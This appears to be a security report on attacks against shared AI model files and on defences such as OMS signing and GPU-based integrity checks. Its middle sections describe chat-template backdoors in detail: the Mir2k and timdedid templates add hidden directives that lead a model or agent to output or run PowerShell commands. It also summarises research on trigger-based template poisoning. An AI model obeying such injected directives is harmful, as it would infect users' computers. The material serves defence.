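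In the second file, Mir2k compressed the program with Deflate, the method that ZIP files use, and left out the headers that normally mark compressed data. Antivirus tools often recognise a program by its signature, a sequence of bytes known to occur in it (not a cryptographic signature). Compression replaces those bytes with others that look almost random, much like quantised weights.

ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. The pickle scanners had nothing to find because the files contained no pickle data. Calculating where the model ends would have exposed both files, because this check can detect extra bytes without recognising what they are.

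### How a later template change activated it

The hidden program did nothing until something extracted it. Mir2k used the chat template to get the user to extract it. Düzgün notes that llama.cpp and similar programs run templates in a restricted engine, which blocks older attacks that used a template to reach the operating system. Mir2k's template didn't need to get past this restriction because it only added text.

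The account was new. On 22 November it created 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. It uploaded its two working models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates. On 26 November it replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart.

The new templates added a hidden message in French telling the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the command-line tool built into Windows. If the user ran the command, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the program from the end of the file and started it. The first version looked for the model at a fixed location in the user's downloads. The second searched the user's whole profile, so it would also work if the user had moved the file.

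Earlier downloads lack this trigger. The attacker may have waited so that the models would gain downloads while their templates still looked harmless. Xet also allowed Mir2k to change a template without uploading several gigabytes of weights again.

The program, which Düzgün calls ollie, gives the attacker remote control of the computer. Faisal reports that about 10.25 MB of it is a copy of Tor, software that hides where network traffic is going. Ollie steals passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, though Cornelißen notes that it cannot read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It marks itself as critical to Windows, so ending its process crashes the computer.

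Because the program was already in the model file, the computer did not have to download it from a suspicious address during the infection, so a firewall or web filter would have had less chance to stop it.

### The timdedid models

The three timdedid repositories contained identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, although one repository's name included "qwen3.8". The files had no program hidden at the end. If the user's last message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive instructing an agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

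Pillar Security had described such templates in July 2025. Its *LLM backdoors at the inference level* warns that an attacker can also make a repository's page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well the method works. They added fewer than ten lines to each template, which had this effect:

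- if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase, the model receives the attacker's instruction followed by the normal prompt
- otherwise, the model receives the normal prompt

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models and four programs for running them. With the trigger, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the models included a web address of the attacker's choosing in more than 80% of cases. They found no measurable change on questions without the trigger, so a user who tries a few ordinary questions would probably notice nothing.

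Filters that look for malicious instructions in the user's message miss these attacks, because the template adds its text after the filter has run. The altered templates also passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. The results don't indicate how often the timdedid attack succeeded, which depended on whether the small Qwen3 model obeyed the directive and whether the user had connected it to an agent that could run commands.

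Models in safetensors or PyTorch format can also have poisoned templates, but they usually store the template in a separate text file, which is easier to inspect and compare.

### Hiding data in the weights themselves

An attacker can also hide a program without making the file larger. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) put 36.9 MB of malware into AlexNet, a 178 MB image-recognition model, and its accuracy fell by less than 1%. VirusTotal scanned the file with many antivirus engines, and none flagged it.

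Düzgün describes EvilModel as using the low bits of the weights. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* instead describes it as overwriting entire weights that had little influence on the result. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) itself tested the low-bit method, which is simpler because the attacker doesn't have to work out which weights matter. The attacker can store one byte of a program by setting the lowest bit of each of eight weights. The capacity is:

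number of weights × bits used in each ÷ 8

A model with 7 billion weights can hold 7,000,000,000 ÷ 8 bytes, or 875 MB, in the lowest bits of its weights, which is enough for 76 copies of ollie. Changing the lowest bit of a bfloat16 weight barely alters it, and about half the weights already have the right bit by chance. The file's length and header stay the same. A search for known byte sequences fails because each hidden byte is spread over eight weights.

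The computer still needs a separate program to collect the bits and run the result. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, assume that a small loader does this when the user opens the model, for example through a pickle file or Python code in the repository. An attacker who can already run a loader could download the malware instead, so hiding it in the weights mainly helps avoid scanners and suspicious network traffic. Wood and Stringer note that real attackers have so far typically kept their malware outside the weights.

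Quantising a 16-bit model to 4 bits destroys data hidden in the lowest bits of its weights. For example, an attacker might use two neighbouring bfloat16 values, 0.07324 and 0.07373, to represent 0 and 1. If the 4-bit format has steps of 0.02, both values round to 0.08 and the hidden bit is lost.

This doesn't help people who download an already quantised file, as most GGUF users do, because the attacker can quantise the model before hiding the data. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so changing its lowest bit does more damage. But ollie needs only 92 million hidden bits, or 1.3% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, so the damage might still be hard to notice.

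Copying the weights unchanged into a new file has the opposite effect to quantising them. If the new file contains only declared data, copying removes any program stored after the last tensor but keeps every bit hidden in the weights.

Wood and Stringer also found a way to hide data in the order of a model's weights, without changing any weight's value. Inside each layer of a language model, one matrix produces a list of intermediate numbers and another combines them. Reordering that list, with matching changes to both matrices, leaves the output the same apart from small rounding errors, so the order can represent data. A list of n numbers has n! possible orders, which can store log₂(n!) bits, rounded down. For example, four numbers have 24 orders and can store 4 bits.

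A list of 14,336 numbers, a realistic length, can store about 22 KB, so a model with one such list in each of 32 layers could hold around 709 KB. That is enough for some malware but far too little for ollie.

The same property lets a user defend against the attack by reordering the weights at random, so that a loader that relies on the order of the hidden bits gets nonsense. Wood and Stringer's method moves every weight in the model, while earlier methods moved less than two-thirds of them. It reduces performance less than quantisation levels that people consider nearly lossless.

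### Why large files are hard to scan

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that the company scans every file at each commit. Cisco has announced that an updated version of its antivirus engine, ClamAV, will scan every public file on the site. But Cornelißen, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the scan covers only files under 2 GB. A user on Hugging Face's forum had earlier asked about the same limit in *ClamAV* after finding that the engine could not scan larger files.

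If the 2 GB limit applies, it probably excluded at least one of the Mir2k files from scanning. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and would exceed the limit even at 2 bits. The small files in a repository, including any Python code, could still be scanned. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, like timdedid's, also fits under 2 GB at 8 bits or fewer, but an antivirus scan would find no program in it.

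A scanner may also fail to open a file. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell. It named the technique nullifAI. PyTorch normally packs its pickle data in a ZIP archive, but the attackers used the 7z format instead. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* explains that this kept Picklescan, one of Hugging Face's scanners, from detecting the malicious code.

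A scanner that cannot open a file should report the failure instead of treating the file as clean. On Hugging Face, a file with no result may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. Users who see no warning can easily mistake the missing result for a clean one.

### False alarms

Scanners can also flag harmless files. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched repositories with YARA, a tool that looks for byte patterns, using 7,657 rules from public collections. At least one rule matched in 2,562 of the 36,697 Hugging Face repositories that contained custom code (6.98%). The whole site had about 2.1 million repositories at the time.

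A rule for JT, a 3D drawing format, produced 82.54% of the matches. These were not signs of malware and presumably came from chance resemblance, since few model repositories have any reason to contain 3D drawings. The next most common rules detect code that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine. Malware does this to avoid analysis, but Siddiq and colleagues did not treat the matches as confirmed malicious behaviour.

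Large files make chance matches more likely. In random data, a particular pattern of k bytes appears about once in every 256^k positions. Windows programs begin with the two letters MZ, which would appear about 69,000 times by chance in a 4.5 GB file. A four-byte pattern would appear about once and an eight-byte pattern almost never. Longer patterns reduce false alarms, but an attacker can avoid matching them by compressing or slightly changing the program.

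Even a low error rate creates a lot of work when malicious files are rare. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan, staff would examine about 2,260 false alarms to find five real cases. The security company JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* states that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

### Which remedies would have worked

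Checking the files against the publisher's digests would not have exposed either campaign, because the attackers published the files themselves, and their digests covered the templates and the hidden program. A signature from Mir2k would also have passed verification.

People can use a digest to find copies of a known malicious file, as Cornelißen did on Ollama's registry. But an attacker can change one unread byte at the end of a GGUF file, which changes the digest but not the model.

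Rejecting undeclared bytes is the simplest remedy for programs hidden at the end of a file. The loader needs only the tensor table and the file's length, so the check takes almost no time even for a model of several terabytes. The loader should also limit the padding between tensors, since an attacker could hide a program in large gaps there. An attacker might then declare the program as a tensor, so the loader should also reject tensors that the model's design does not use.

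Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, finds suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running the model, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. The rebuilt file has a new digest, so an operator should check the original file's digest against the publisher's before rebuilding, then record the new one. The tool first appeared on 27 November, and Cornelißen, who has not tested it, recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

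Reviewing templates looks more manageable than reviewing weights. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* warns that most people know little about the instructions their models receive when they run. But Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. One person spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about 13 working weeks. A registry could then flag any template not on the reviewed list.

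Users can also compare a quantised copy's template with the original developer's. Some differences are legitimate corrections, but an instruction to run a command should stand out. ThreatRoundup recommends giving llama.cpp a reviewed template to use instead of the one in the file. This would have disabled the instructions in both campaigns, though ollie would have stayed on the disk.

| Measure | Program after the last tensor | Poisoned template | Data in the weights' lowest bits |
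| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing with the publisher's digest | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rejecting undeclared bytes | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rebuilding the file with the same weights | Removes it | Removes it only if the template is cleaned or replaced | Leaves it |
| Supplying a reviewed template | Leaves it, but removes Mir2k's trigger | Bypasses it | Leaves it |
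| Quantising from 16 bits to 4 | Removes it if the new file contains only declared data | Leaves it if the tool copies the settings | Destroys it |

Restricting how the model's output is used would protect users even if all of these checks failed. ThreatRoundup advises people not to paste a command from a model into a terminal unless they understand exactly what it does. It also recommends running agents that can execute commands on a disposable virtual machine, away from the user's real accounts.

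## OpenSSF Model Signing and its use at NVIDIA

A publisher's signature lets users detect an altered model even if an intruder controls the registry that delivers it. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a common format for such signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, describe its contents in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA had begun signing the models in its registry, NGC, in March 2025.

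### Why models need a signed list of files

Software publishers often sign one large file, such as the disk image of an operating system. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why this works badly for models. The publisher would have to pack the whole repository into one file, then hash and sign it again after correcting a single line of the configuration. Users would also have to download the whole file again, which for Kimi K3 takes three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. A computer checking the file has to read every byte, but it can hash the file piece by piece, so Red Hat is wrong to say that the whole file must be loaded into memory.

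If a publisher signs each file of a model separately, an attacker can combine the weights of one signed version with the tokenizer of another. Every signature is still valid, even though the publisher never released that combination, and the model may produce nonsense.

OMS instead puts one signature on a manifest that lists a digest for every file. The signature ties the files together, and the separate digests let software check one file at a time. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of a repository that offers the same weights in safetensors and pickle format. A user who needs only one format can check only those files.

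A download program could also use the manifest during a long transfer by fetching it first, checking the signature, and then hashing each file as it arrived. A 17 GB shard of Kimi K3 takes 2 minutes 16 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, so the program could detect a bad first shard then instead of at the end of the full download, which takes three and a half hours.

### How the tool makes a signature

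OpenSSF's `model_signing` tool turns a folder into a signature file in six steps:

1. It hashes every file in the folder, working on several at once.
2. It lists the files' paths and digests in a manifest.
3. It computes one root digest for the whole model.
4. It writes the manifest and root digest as a statement in a standard format.
5. It signs the statement.
6. It saves the statement, the signature and the material for checking them in one file, normally called `model.sig`.

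In step 1, the tool can also divide very large files into portions, which are 1 GB by default according to the signing project's release notes. SHA-256 must process its input in order because each step needs the previous result. Hashing a 17 GB file whole therefore uses only one processor core, while dividing it into 17 portions lets the tool use up to 17 cores. Kimi K3 would have about 1,600 portions, and their digests would total about 50 KB.

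The manifest needs a canonical form, a fixed way of writing it down. Otherwise, two programs might list the same files in a different order or with different spacing, and a signature on one list would not be valid for the other because their bytes would differ.

For the root digest, the tool puts the files in alphabetical order, joins their digests h1 to hn end to end, and hashes the result:

root = H(h1 ‖ h2 ‖ … ‖ hn)

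This is a hash tree with only one level, flatter than Xet's. It gives the model a short identifier that other documents can cite and users can pin. Red Hat's build of the tool, *rh model signing*, has a `digest` command that prints this value without signing anything. The root is computed without the file names, so renaming a file without changing the file order would leave it the same. Verification would still fail, because the signature also covers the names.

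Sources differ on the subject of the statement in step 4, which is the thing the claim is about. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes it as a list of paths and digests, while *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by the contributor ralphbean, describes it as the root digest. The first probably describes an older layout. In both cases the signature covers the whole model.

The statement follows in-toto, a standard format for claims about software. An envelope called DSSE holds the statement and the signature, and a Sigstore bundle holds the envelope together with the signer's public key or certificate. The bundle is a separate file, so the publisher does not have to change the model, and signing works the same way for safetensors, GGUF or any later format. CoSAI considered storing signatures inside model files but rejected this because every format would need its own method.

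### Three ways to identify the signer

The user also needs to know whose key made the signature, and OMS allows three ways to establish this.

With a bare key, the publisher gives users the public key directly. This is simple, but each user has to get the right key from a source they trust. The publisher can keep the secret key on a hardware device to make it harder to copy.

An authority issues a certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to a named organisation. Users who trust the authority can then check signatures from many publishers. A publisher can also issue its own certificate, but that is little better than a bare key because nobody else has confirmed the name.

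The tool's default method uses Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free signing service:

1. The signer logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming their identity.
2. The tool creates a new key pair and sends the token and public key to Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. The authority issues a certificate that connects the key to the login and expires soon afterwards.
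4. The tool signs the statement and discards the secret key.
5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, and the tool saves proof of the entry in the bundle.

An automated build system can sign in a similar way under its own identity. The certificate's short life isn't a problem for large models, because the tool can finish hashing before it requests the certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the signature after the certificate has expired. The log entry shows the time of signing, so users can check that the certificate was valid then.

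Google (2025) recommends this method because the average developer does not want to look after keys and replace them when they leak. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) also proposes Sigstore for open models.

### What a transparency log adds

Sigstore's log is a transparency log, meaning anyone can read it and nobody should be able to change or remove an entry unnoticed. The log is a hash tree, so Sigstore can prove that an entry is among a billion others by supplying about 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

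A thief who obtains a publisher's secret key can sign an altered model and send it to one company. Without a log, only that company sees the signature, and the publisher may never learn of it. If the company's software accepts only signatures in the log, the thief has to add an entry that the publisher can see. Sigstore makes the same argument about an employee who secretly signs a model in their employer's name.

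This works only if somebody reads the log. Sigstore tells publishers to watch it for their own identity and is developing a monitor to do so automatically. A publisher can still sign two versions of a model and give them to different users, although both signatures would be public. Google's claim that the log also ensures that every user gets the same model is therefore too strong.

The log also has a central operator. Josefsson (2026) accepted this point in a security mailing list discussion, *Best practices for signature verifcation*, but did not consider it a major problem because outside monitors and witnesses watch the log. Organisations that don't want to publish their signing activity can run a private Sigstore service.

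### Verifying a model with three files

Take a folder with three files, with invented digests cut to four digits:

- `config.json`: 3f9a
- `model.safetensors`: b07c
- `tokenizer.json`: 58e1

The publisher signs the manifest, and a user downloads the folder with `model.sig`. The user runs the tool, specifying the expected signer. The tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, then hashes the files on disk to build a second manifest and compares it with the signed one.

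| What happened to the folder | What the tool finds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The same three digests | Passes |
| Someone edited `config.json` | e611 instead of 3f9a | Fails |
| Someone deleted `config.json` | Two files instead of three | Fails |
| Someone added `helper.py` | A file that the manifest does not list | Fails by default |
| An attacker edited `config.json` and updated the manifest | The signature does not fit the manifest | Fails |
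| An attacker signed the new manifest with their own key | The signer is not the one the user expects | Fails |
| An attacker deleted `model.sig` | No signature to check | Depends on the user |

In a demonstration, Red Hat signed and verified one of IBM's Granite models, then deleted `config.json` and ran the check again. The tool reported a signature mismatch.

Since October 2025, the tool has had an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that accepts files the signature doesn't cover. Users can then keep notes or logs in the model's folder, but a program that looks for optional files by name, such as a chat template, might load one that an attacker added. The signer can also leave paths out of the manifest, and the tool won't detect changes to those files.

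If the signature file is missing, the user has to decide what to do. Most models have never had a signature, so a missing one doesn't look suspicious. An operator can avoid this problem by having the server refuse any model without a valid signature from an approved publisher.

The checking tool can itself be faulty. In version 1.0, the command printed a success message and returned a success code even when verification failed, so an automated script that relied on that code would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

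### NVIDIA's registry

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes on NGC, and that NGC was the first major registry to offer signed models. NVIDIA signs each version just before publication. A "Signed" badge appears on the model's page, and NGC's command-line program shows which models have a signed version.

To verify a signed model, a user installs the OpenSSF tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate and runs the check. NVIDIA's example is a 131.43 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Since the user checks the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, a valid signature shows that NVIDIA approved this copy, but not that Meta did.

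Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions get the certificate from NGC's own web service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and a new user's check would succeed. A digest downloaded from the same server as its file has the same weakness. A user who saved the certificate earlier would notice the attack, because the intruder's signature would fail verification against the saved copy. New users could compare the certificate's fingerprint, which the tool can display, with one that NVIDIA publishes elsewhere.

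NVIDIA also signs later than CoSAI recommends. CoSAI advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights between training and release. NVIDIA's signature protects the model after that period, though CoSAI does consider a second signature at publication worthwhile.

NVIDIA started signing models before the format was final. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version on 4 April 2025. A later update restored support for signatures in an experimental format that some companies were already using, and reproduced the bugs in the old method. NVIDIA's first signatures probably used this experimental format.

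### IBM, Kaggle and model servers

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to expect the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and to make sure that they have not added, removed or changed any files.

Google's Kaggle site has tested automatic model signing. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes the prototype. A developer uploads a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it under the developer's Kaggle identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. Access rules limit who can sign for an organisation.

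Automatic signing takes publishers almost no effort, but it protects less against stolen accounts. If someone uses a stolen login to upload an altered model, the software will sign that model too. Keeping the signing key separate from the upload account would prevent this.

Servers rarely check model signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, and KServe, which uses it to serve models. Operators can make Kubernetes require signatures on packaged software before it starts, but KServe usually downloads the model afterwards, so those checks don't cover the weights. An existing add-on can verify a model at startup, but only on servers that an operator has labelled for it.

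Kliukovkin proposed that KServe's downloader verify models itself, and found that hashing during the download adds less than 0.1% to delivery time. The proposal, still under review in July 2026, would let operators require a pinned digest, a signature from an approved publisher, or both. If operators required only a signature, an attacker could substitute an older model from the same publisher, with a flaw that the publisher has since fixed, because the old signature is still valid. Requiring both would prevent this.

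### Support on Hugging Face

A publisher can upload `model.sig` to Hugging Face like any other file, and users can verify it themselves. Hugging Face does not appear to check these signatures or display a badge for them. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, project lead Mihai Maruseac mentioned only NVIDIA and Kaggle as registries that had adopted model signing. He said the project still needed more registries, along with programs such as PyTorch and Ollama.

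Hugging Face supports an older method, in which developers sign individual Git commits. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, examined 2.02 million commits from 2023 and found that about 1,240 were signed. Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits examined. The researchers could not find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face did not publish the developers' public keys. Developers can also mix signed and unsigned commits, so a valid signature on the latest commit doesn't cover the whole model.

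The same study suggests that requiring signatures might raise the share of files that are signed. In 2023, 97.1% of files on Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, were signed, compared with less than 2% on each of the other three registries. News of major attacks had no measurable effect. The comparison between registries is not a controlled experiment, but the difference is so large that Maven Central's policy is the likely explanation.

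NVIDIA may soon be able to set that policy. On 3 September 2026, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the company had agreed to buy the registry for $12.93 billion. He promised stronger infrastructure and continued support for models from every developer, but these promises don't commit Hugging Face to signing. The deal has had no visible effect on signing so far. NVIDIA's practice would also be hard to copy, since NGC signs models from one company, while Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million from a huge number of accounts. Automatic signing at upload, as on Kaggle, seems more realistic.

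No one appears to have published how many models have OMS signatures or how many users verify them. Counting entries in Sigstore's log would not give the total, because publishers who sign with their own keys or certificates, as NVIDIA does, don't have to use the log. Kliukovkin's finding that verification on servers is still manual suggests that few users verify signatures.

### A valid signature on a harmful model

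Since a developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor, CoSAI wants publishers to be accountable for what they sign. Besides a list of files, a publisher can sign a claim about how the model was made or how it scored on a test. If the claim turns out to be false, users know who made it and can stop trusting that publisher. This should influence a company with a reputation to lose, but would hardly deter someone like Mir2k, who used a new account to spread malware.

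The current format allows one claim per file, so a model that has gone through many steps could have dozens of signature files. OpenSSF plans to combine them in version 2. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line, such as one recording a poor test result, and the remaining claims would still verify.

### Stolen keys and stolen logins

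Someone who steals a publisher's long-lived signing key can sign altered models until the publisher notices and users stop accepting the key. Keeping the key safe would not have stopped the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, which CoSAI gives as an example of a leaked key. The attackers inserted their code before SolarWinds built and signed its software, so the company signed it with its own key.

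Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but an attacker who takes over the signer's login can request a new certificate and sign an altered model. The publisher might notice this in the log, but recovering the account does not cancel the signature. Because the certificate was valid when the attacker signed, the altered model will continue to pass verification, and the publisher has to tell users to reject its digest.

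### Knowing whose signature to expect

Users give the tool the signer's identity and the login provider that confirmed it. The provider matters because a careless one might confirm an email address for someone who doesn't own it.

If users copy the expected identity from the model's page, a fake page can give them the wrong one. Someone who mistook EleuterAI for EleutherAI would enter EleuterAI's identity, and the altered GPT-J would pass verification. Josefsson argues that the designers of newer signing tools have given up on distributing public keys reliably, a problem that the designers of the older system PGP at least tried to solve. Sigstore replaces an unfamiliar key with a readable name, which makes a mistake easier to spot, but users still have to find the right name. A company can look up the identity once on the publisher's official website and put it in a list for all its servers.

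The identity also doesn't show which registry the file came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a model uploaded to two registries has the same signature on both. Users can therefore download from any mirror and still detect altered weights, but a company can't use the signature to prove that its servers used only an approved registry.

### Signing only the weights

OMS covers every file in the folder by default, but some organisations sign only the weights or the software package. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) examines what an attacker can do with the unsigned files. The study left the weights unchanged and used a wrapper script, which prepares the prompt and formats the model's answer, and a metadata file that the script reads.

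The researchers hid a short piece of text, the marker, in the wrapper. Before showing an answer, the wrapper makes two checks:

- HMAC(k, marker) = a, where k is a secret key and a is a value in the metadata file
- SHA-256(wrapper) = b, where b is another value in the metadata file

If both checks succeed, the wrapper changes the answer, for instance by adding a banner. Otherwise it shows the answer unchanged. The second check ignores spacing and comments, so reformatting the script does not disable the attack. Someone who examines only the metadata sees just two digests, which look like ordinary security data.

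Arif and colleagues tested 15 models, each in five versions of the setup, which made 75 combinations. The checks gave the intended result every time and added less than 0.5% to the response time on average. The team then measured how often the changed answer still appeared after they applied various defences. These are the results for the five main models:

| Model | No defence | Partial signing | PromptShield, which filters suspicious text |
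| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 75% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 100% | 78% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 82% | 76% |

With partial signing, the average fell from 95% to 78%. This drop is hard to attribute to the signature, which did not cover the wrapper or the metadata. Verification should have succeeded and left the attack working as before. Arif and colleagues attribute the variation to the way their tests displayed, parsed and filtered answers. It is safer to conclude that partial signing does not stop the attack and that the exact percentages are a poor measure of how much it helps.

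The changes were harmless stand-ins for real attacks. In a separate test, adding a banner, altering a disclaimer or emphasising text worked every time. Reordering recommendations worked in 17% of cases and reordering sources in 0.5%. These rates were low mostly because few answers contained a suitable list.

The attack also requires someone to supply the key k on the machine that runs the wrapper, because the published files do not contain it. An outsider who only uploads files to a registry cannot do that. A malicious developer with access to the deployment could, but might also have simpler ways to change the answers. An outsider could instead use a plain trigger in the wrapper without a key, but a reviewer would find it more easily.

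Arif and colleagues acknowledge that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack. Changing either file then breaks the original publisher's signature. They also propose a program that could detect changes made after the signature check by comparing the running wrapper with a trusted digest.

The wrapper often comes from a different source from the model. A company may download signed weights from NVIDIA, write its own prompt script and take a formatting library from GitHub. NVIDIA's signature can't cover files that NVIDIA never saw, so the company has to review the complete set and sign it again before deployment. It also needs to sign again if it quantises the model.

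## Checking hundreds of gigabytes at load time: Sentry and Intel's GPU hashing

The OpenSSF signing tool checks a model's files on disk. A server then opens the same files again to run the model, and someone may have changed them in between. This check-to-use gap exists even when one script verifies the model and loads it immediately afterwards, and it is longer for larger models.

If a tool hashes a model's six 17 GB shards one after another at 1 GB per second, it finishes the first shard after 17 seconds and the last after 102 seconds. During the 85 seconds in between, an attacker who can write to the disk can replace the first shard. The tool doesn't read that shard again, so it still reports success, and the server loads the replacement.

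Checking the weights as the server loads them closes most of this gap, but this check can't be left to run overnight like one done after download. The GPUs sit idle during loading, and users may be waiting, for instance when a service starts extra servers to handle a rush of requests. Operators may therefore rely on the saved result of an earlier check, even though the model may have changed since.

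Two projects try to make the check fast enough by moving it onto the GPU. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, Purdue University, 2025) presents a working program and its timings. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, Intel, 2025) proposes a broader design, part of which depends on future hardware.

### Why a hash tree is faster

SHA-256 processes a file in blocks of 64 bytes. It starts from a fixed value s0 and mixes in the blocks b1, b2 and so on, one at a time:

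s1 = h(s0, b1), s2 = h(s1, b2), s3 = h(s2, b3), …

The last value is the digest. Each step needs the previous result, so the roughly 1.56 billion steps for a 100 GB file must run one after another.

A hash tree removes most of the waiting. Sentry uses blocks of 8,192 bytes, so a 100 GB model has about 12.2 million blocks, and the digest of each is a leaf of the tree. No leaf depends on another, so a GPU can compute thousands at once. It then hashes the digests together in pairs, which halves their number at each level. Since 12.2 million lies between 2^23 and 2^24, reaching the root takes 24 levels.

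With SHA-256, hashing an 8,192-byte block takes 129 steps, including one for padding, and joining two digests takes 2. The longest chain of steps that must run one after another is therefore 129 + 24 × 2 = 177, instead of 1.56 billion, while the total rises by only about 2%.

A tree also makes small updates faster. A developer who has kept the tree, which takes up about 780 MB, can change one block and recompute only its leaf and the 24 digests above it. A server that doesn't trust a file has to hash every block, because it doesn't know which ones changed.

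The root of the tree differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so a server can't compare it with the digest on a Hugging Face page. The publisher therefore has to compute and sign the root using the same block size and rules as the server.

### Adding digests together

Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which combines the digests of the blocks by adding them:

LtHash(M1, …, Mk) = h(M1) + h(M2) + … + h(Mk) mod q

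Here M1 to Mk are the blocks and h is an ordinary hash function, BLAKE2b in Sentry's case. Sentry splits each 64-byte digest into 32 numbers of 16 bits and adds the numbers in the same position across digests. It sets q to 2^16 (65,536), so it discards any carry.

For example, suppose digests had only two numbers, with h(A) = (60,000, 12) and h(B) = (8,000, 30). The first numbers add up to 68,000, which wraps to 2,464, and the second numbers add up to 42. The total is (2,464, 42) whether the program adds A or B first.

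This lets a GPU add the digests of small layers while it is still hashing large ones. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests, doing so made the version that hashes each layer separately 5% to 41% faster. Updates are also simpler than with a tree. To replace a block, the developer subtracts its old digest from the total and adds the new one, without storing any other digests.

But if order doesn't matter, an attacker can swap two blocks of weights without changing the total. Sentry therefore hashes each block together with its position in the model. Moving block A from position 1 to position 2 then changes its digest from h(1, A) to h(2, A).

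Gan and Ghodsi write that they include the block's index, but their pseudocode for the layer-by-layer version includes only the layer's number. A program that followed the pseudocode exactly would miss a swap of two blocks within one layer.

Sentry's lattice digest is also probably too short to stop a determined attacker. An attacker who can make harmless changes to many blocks can search for a combination whose digests add up to the original total. This is much easier than finding two inputs with the same BLAKE2b digest, and a large model has millions of blocks to vary. The published lattice hash that Sentry builds on used 1,024 numbers per digest to make the search impractical, but Sentry uses only 32. The tree is therefore the safer choice for model weights.

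### How Sentry checks a model

Gan and Ghodsi assume that an attacker can alter a model at any point before it reaches GPU memory, whether on the network, at the registry or on the user's disk. They trust the software that signs and checks the model, and assume users can find the right public key. They want a check before every use because insiders can alter models too. One of their examples is an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

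Sentry hashes the weights after they arrive in GPU memory and compares the result with a signed digest. This also suits servers that use GPUDirect, NVIDIA's method for sending data from storage to the GPU without passing through main memory. Checking the weights on the CPU would mean sending them through main memory, which is slower.

PyTorch scatters a model's tensors across GPU memory, wherever there is room. Sentry has three ways of dealing with this:

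| Layout | Method | Extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coalesced | Copies all tensors into one continuous block, then hashes it | 8,623 MB | Needs room for a second copy of the model |
| Per-layer | Builds a tree for each tensor, then joins the roots | 54 MB | Slow for models with many tensors |
| In-place | Uses a table of addresses to hash each tensor where it is | 54 MB | Gives no separate digest for each layer |

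With the coalesced layout, a GPU with 48 GB of memory can check a model of at most 24 GB. The per-layer layout can show which part of a model changed, which is useful when a developer has retrained only a few layers.

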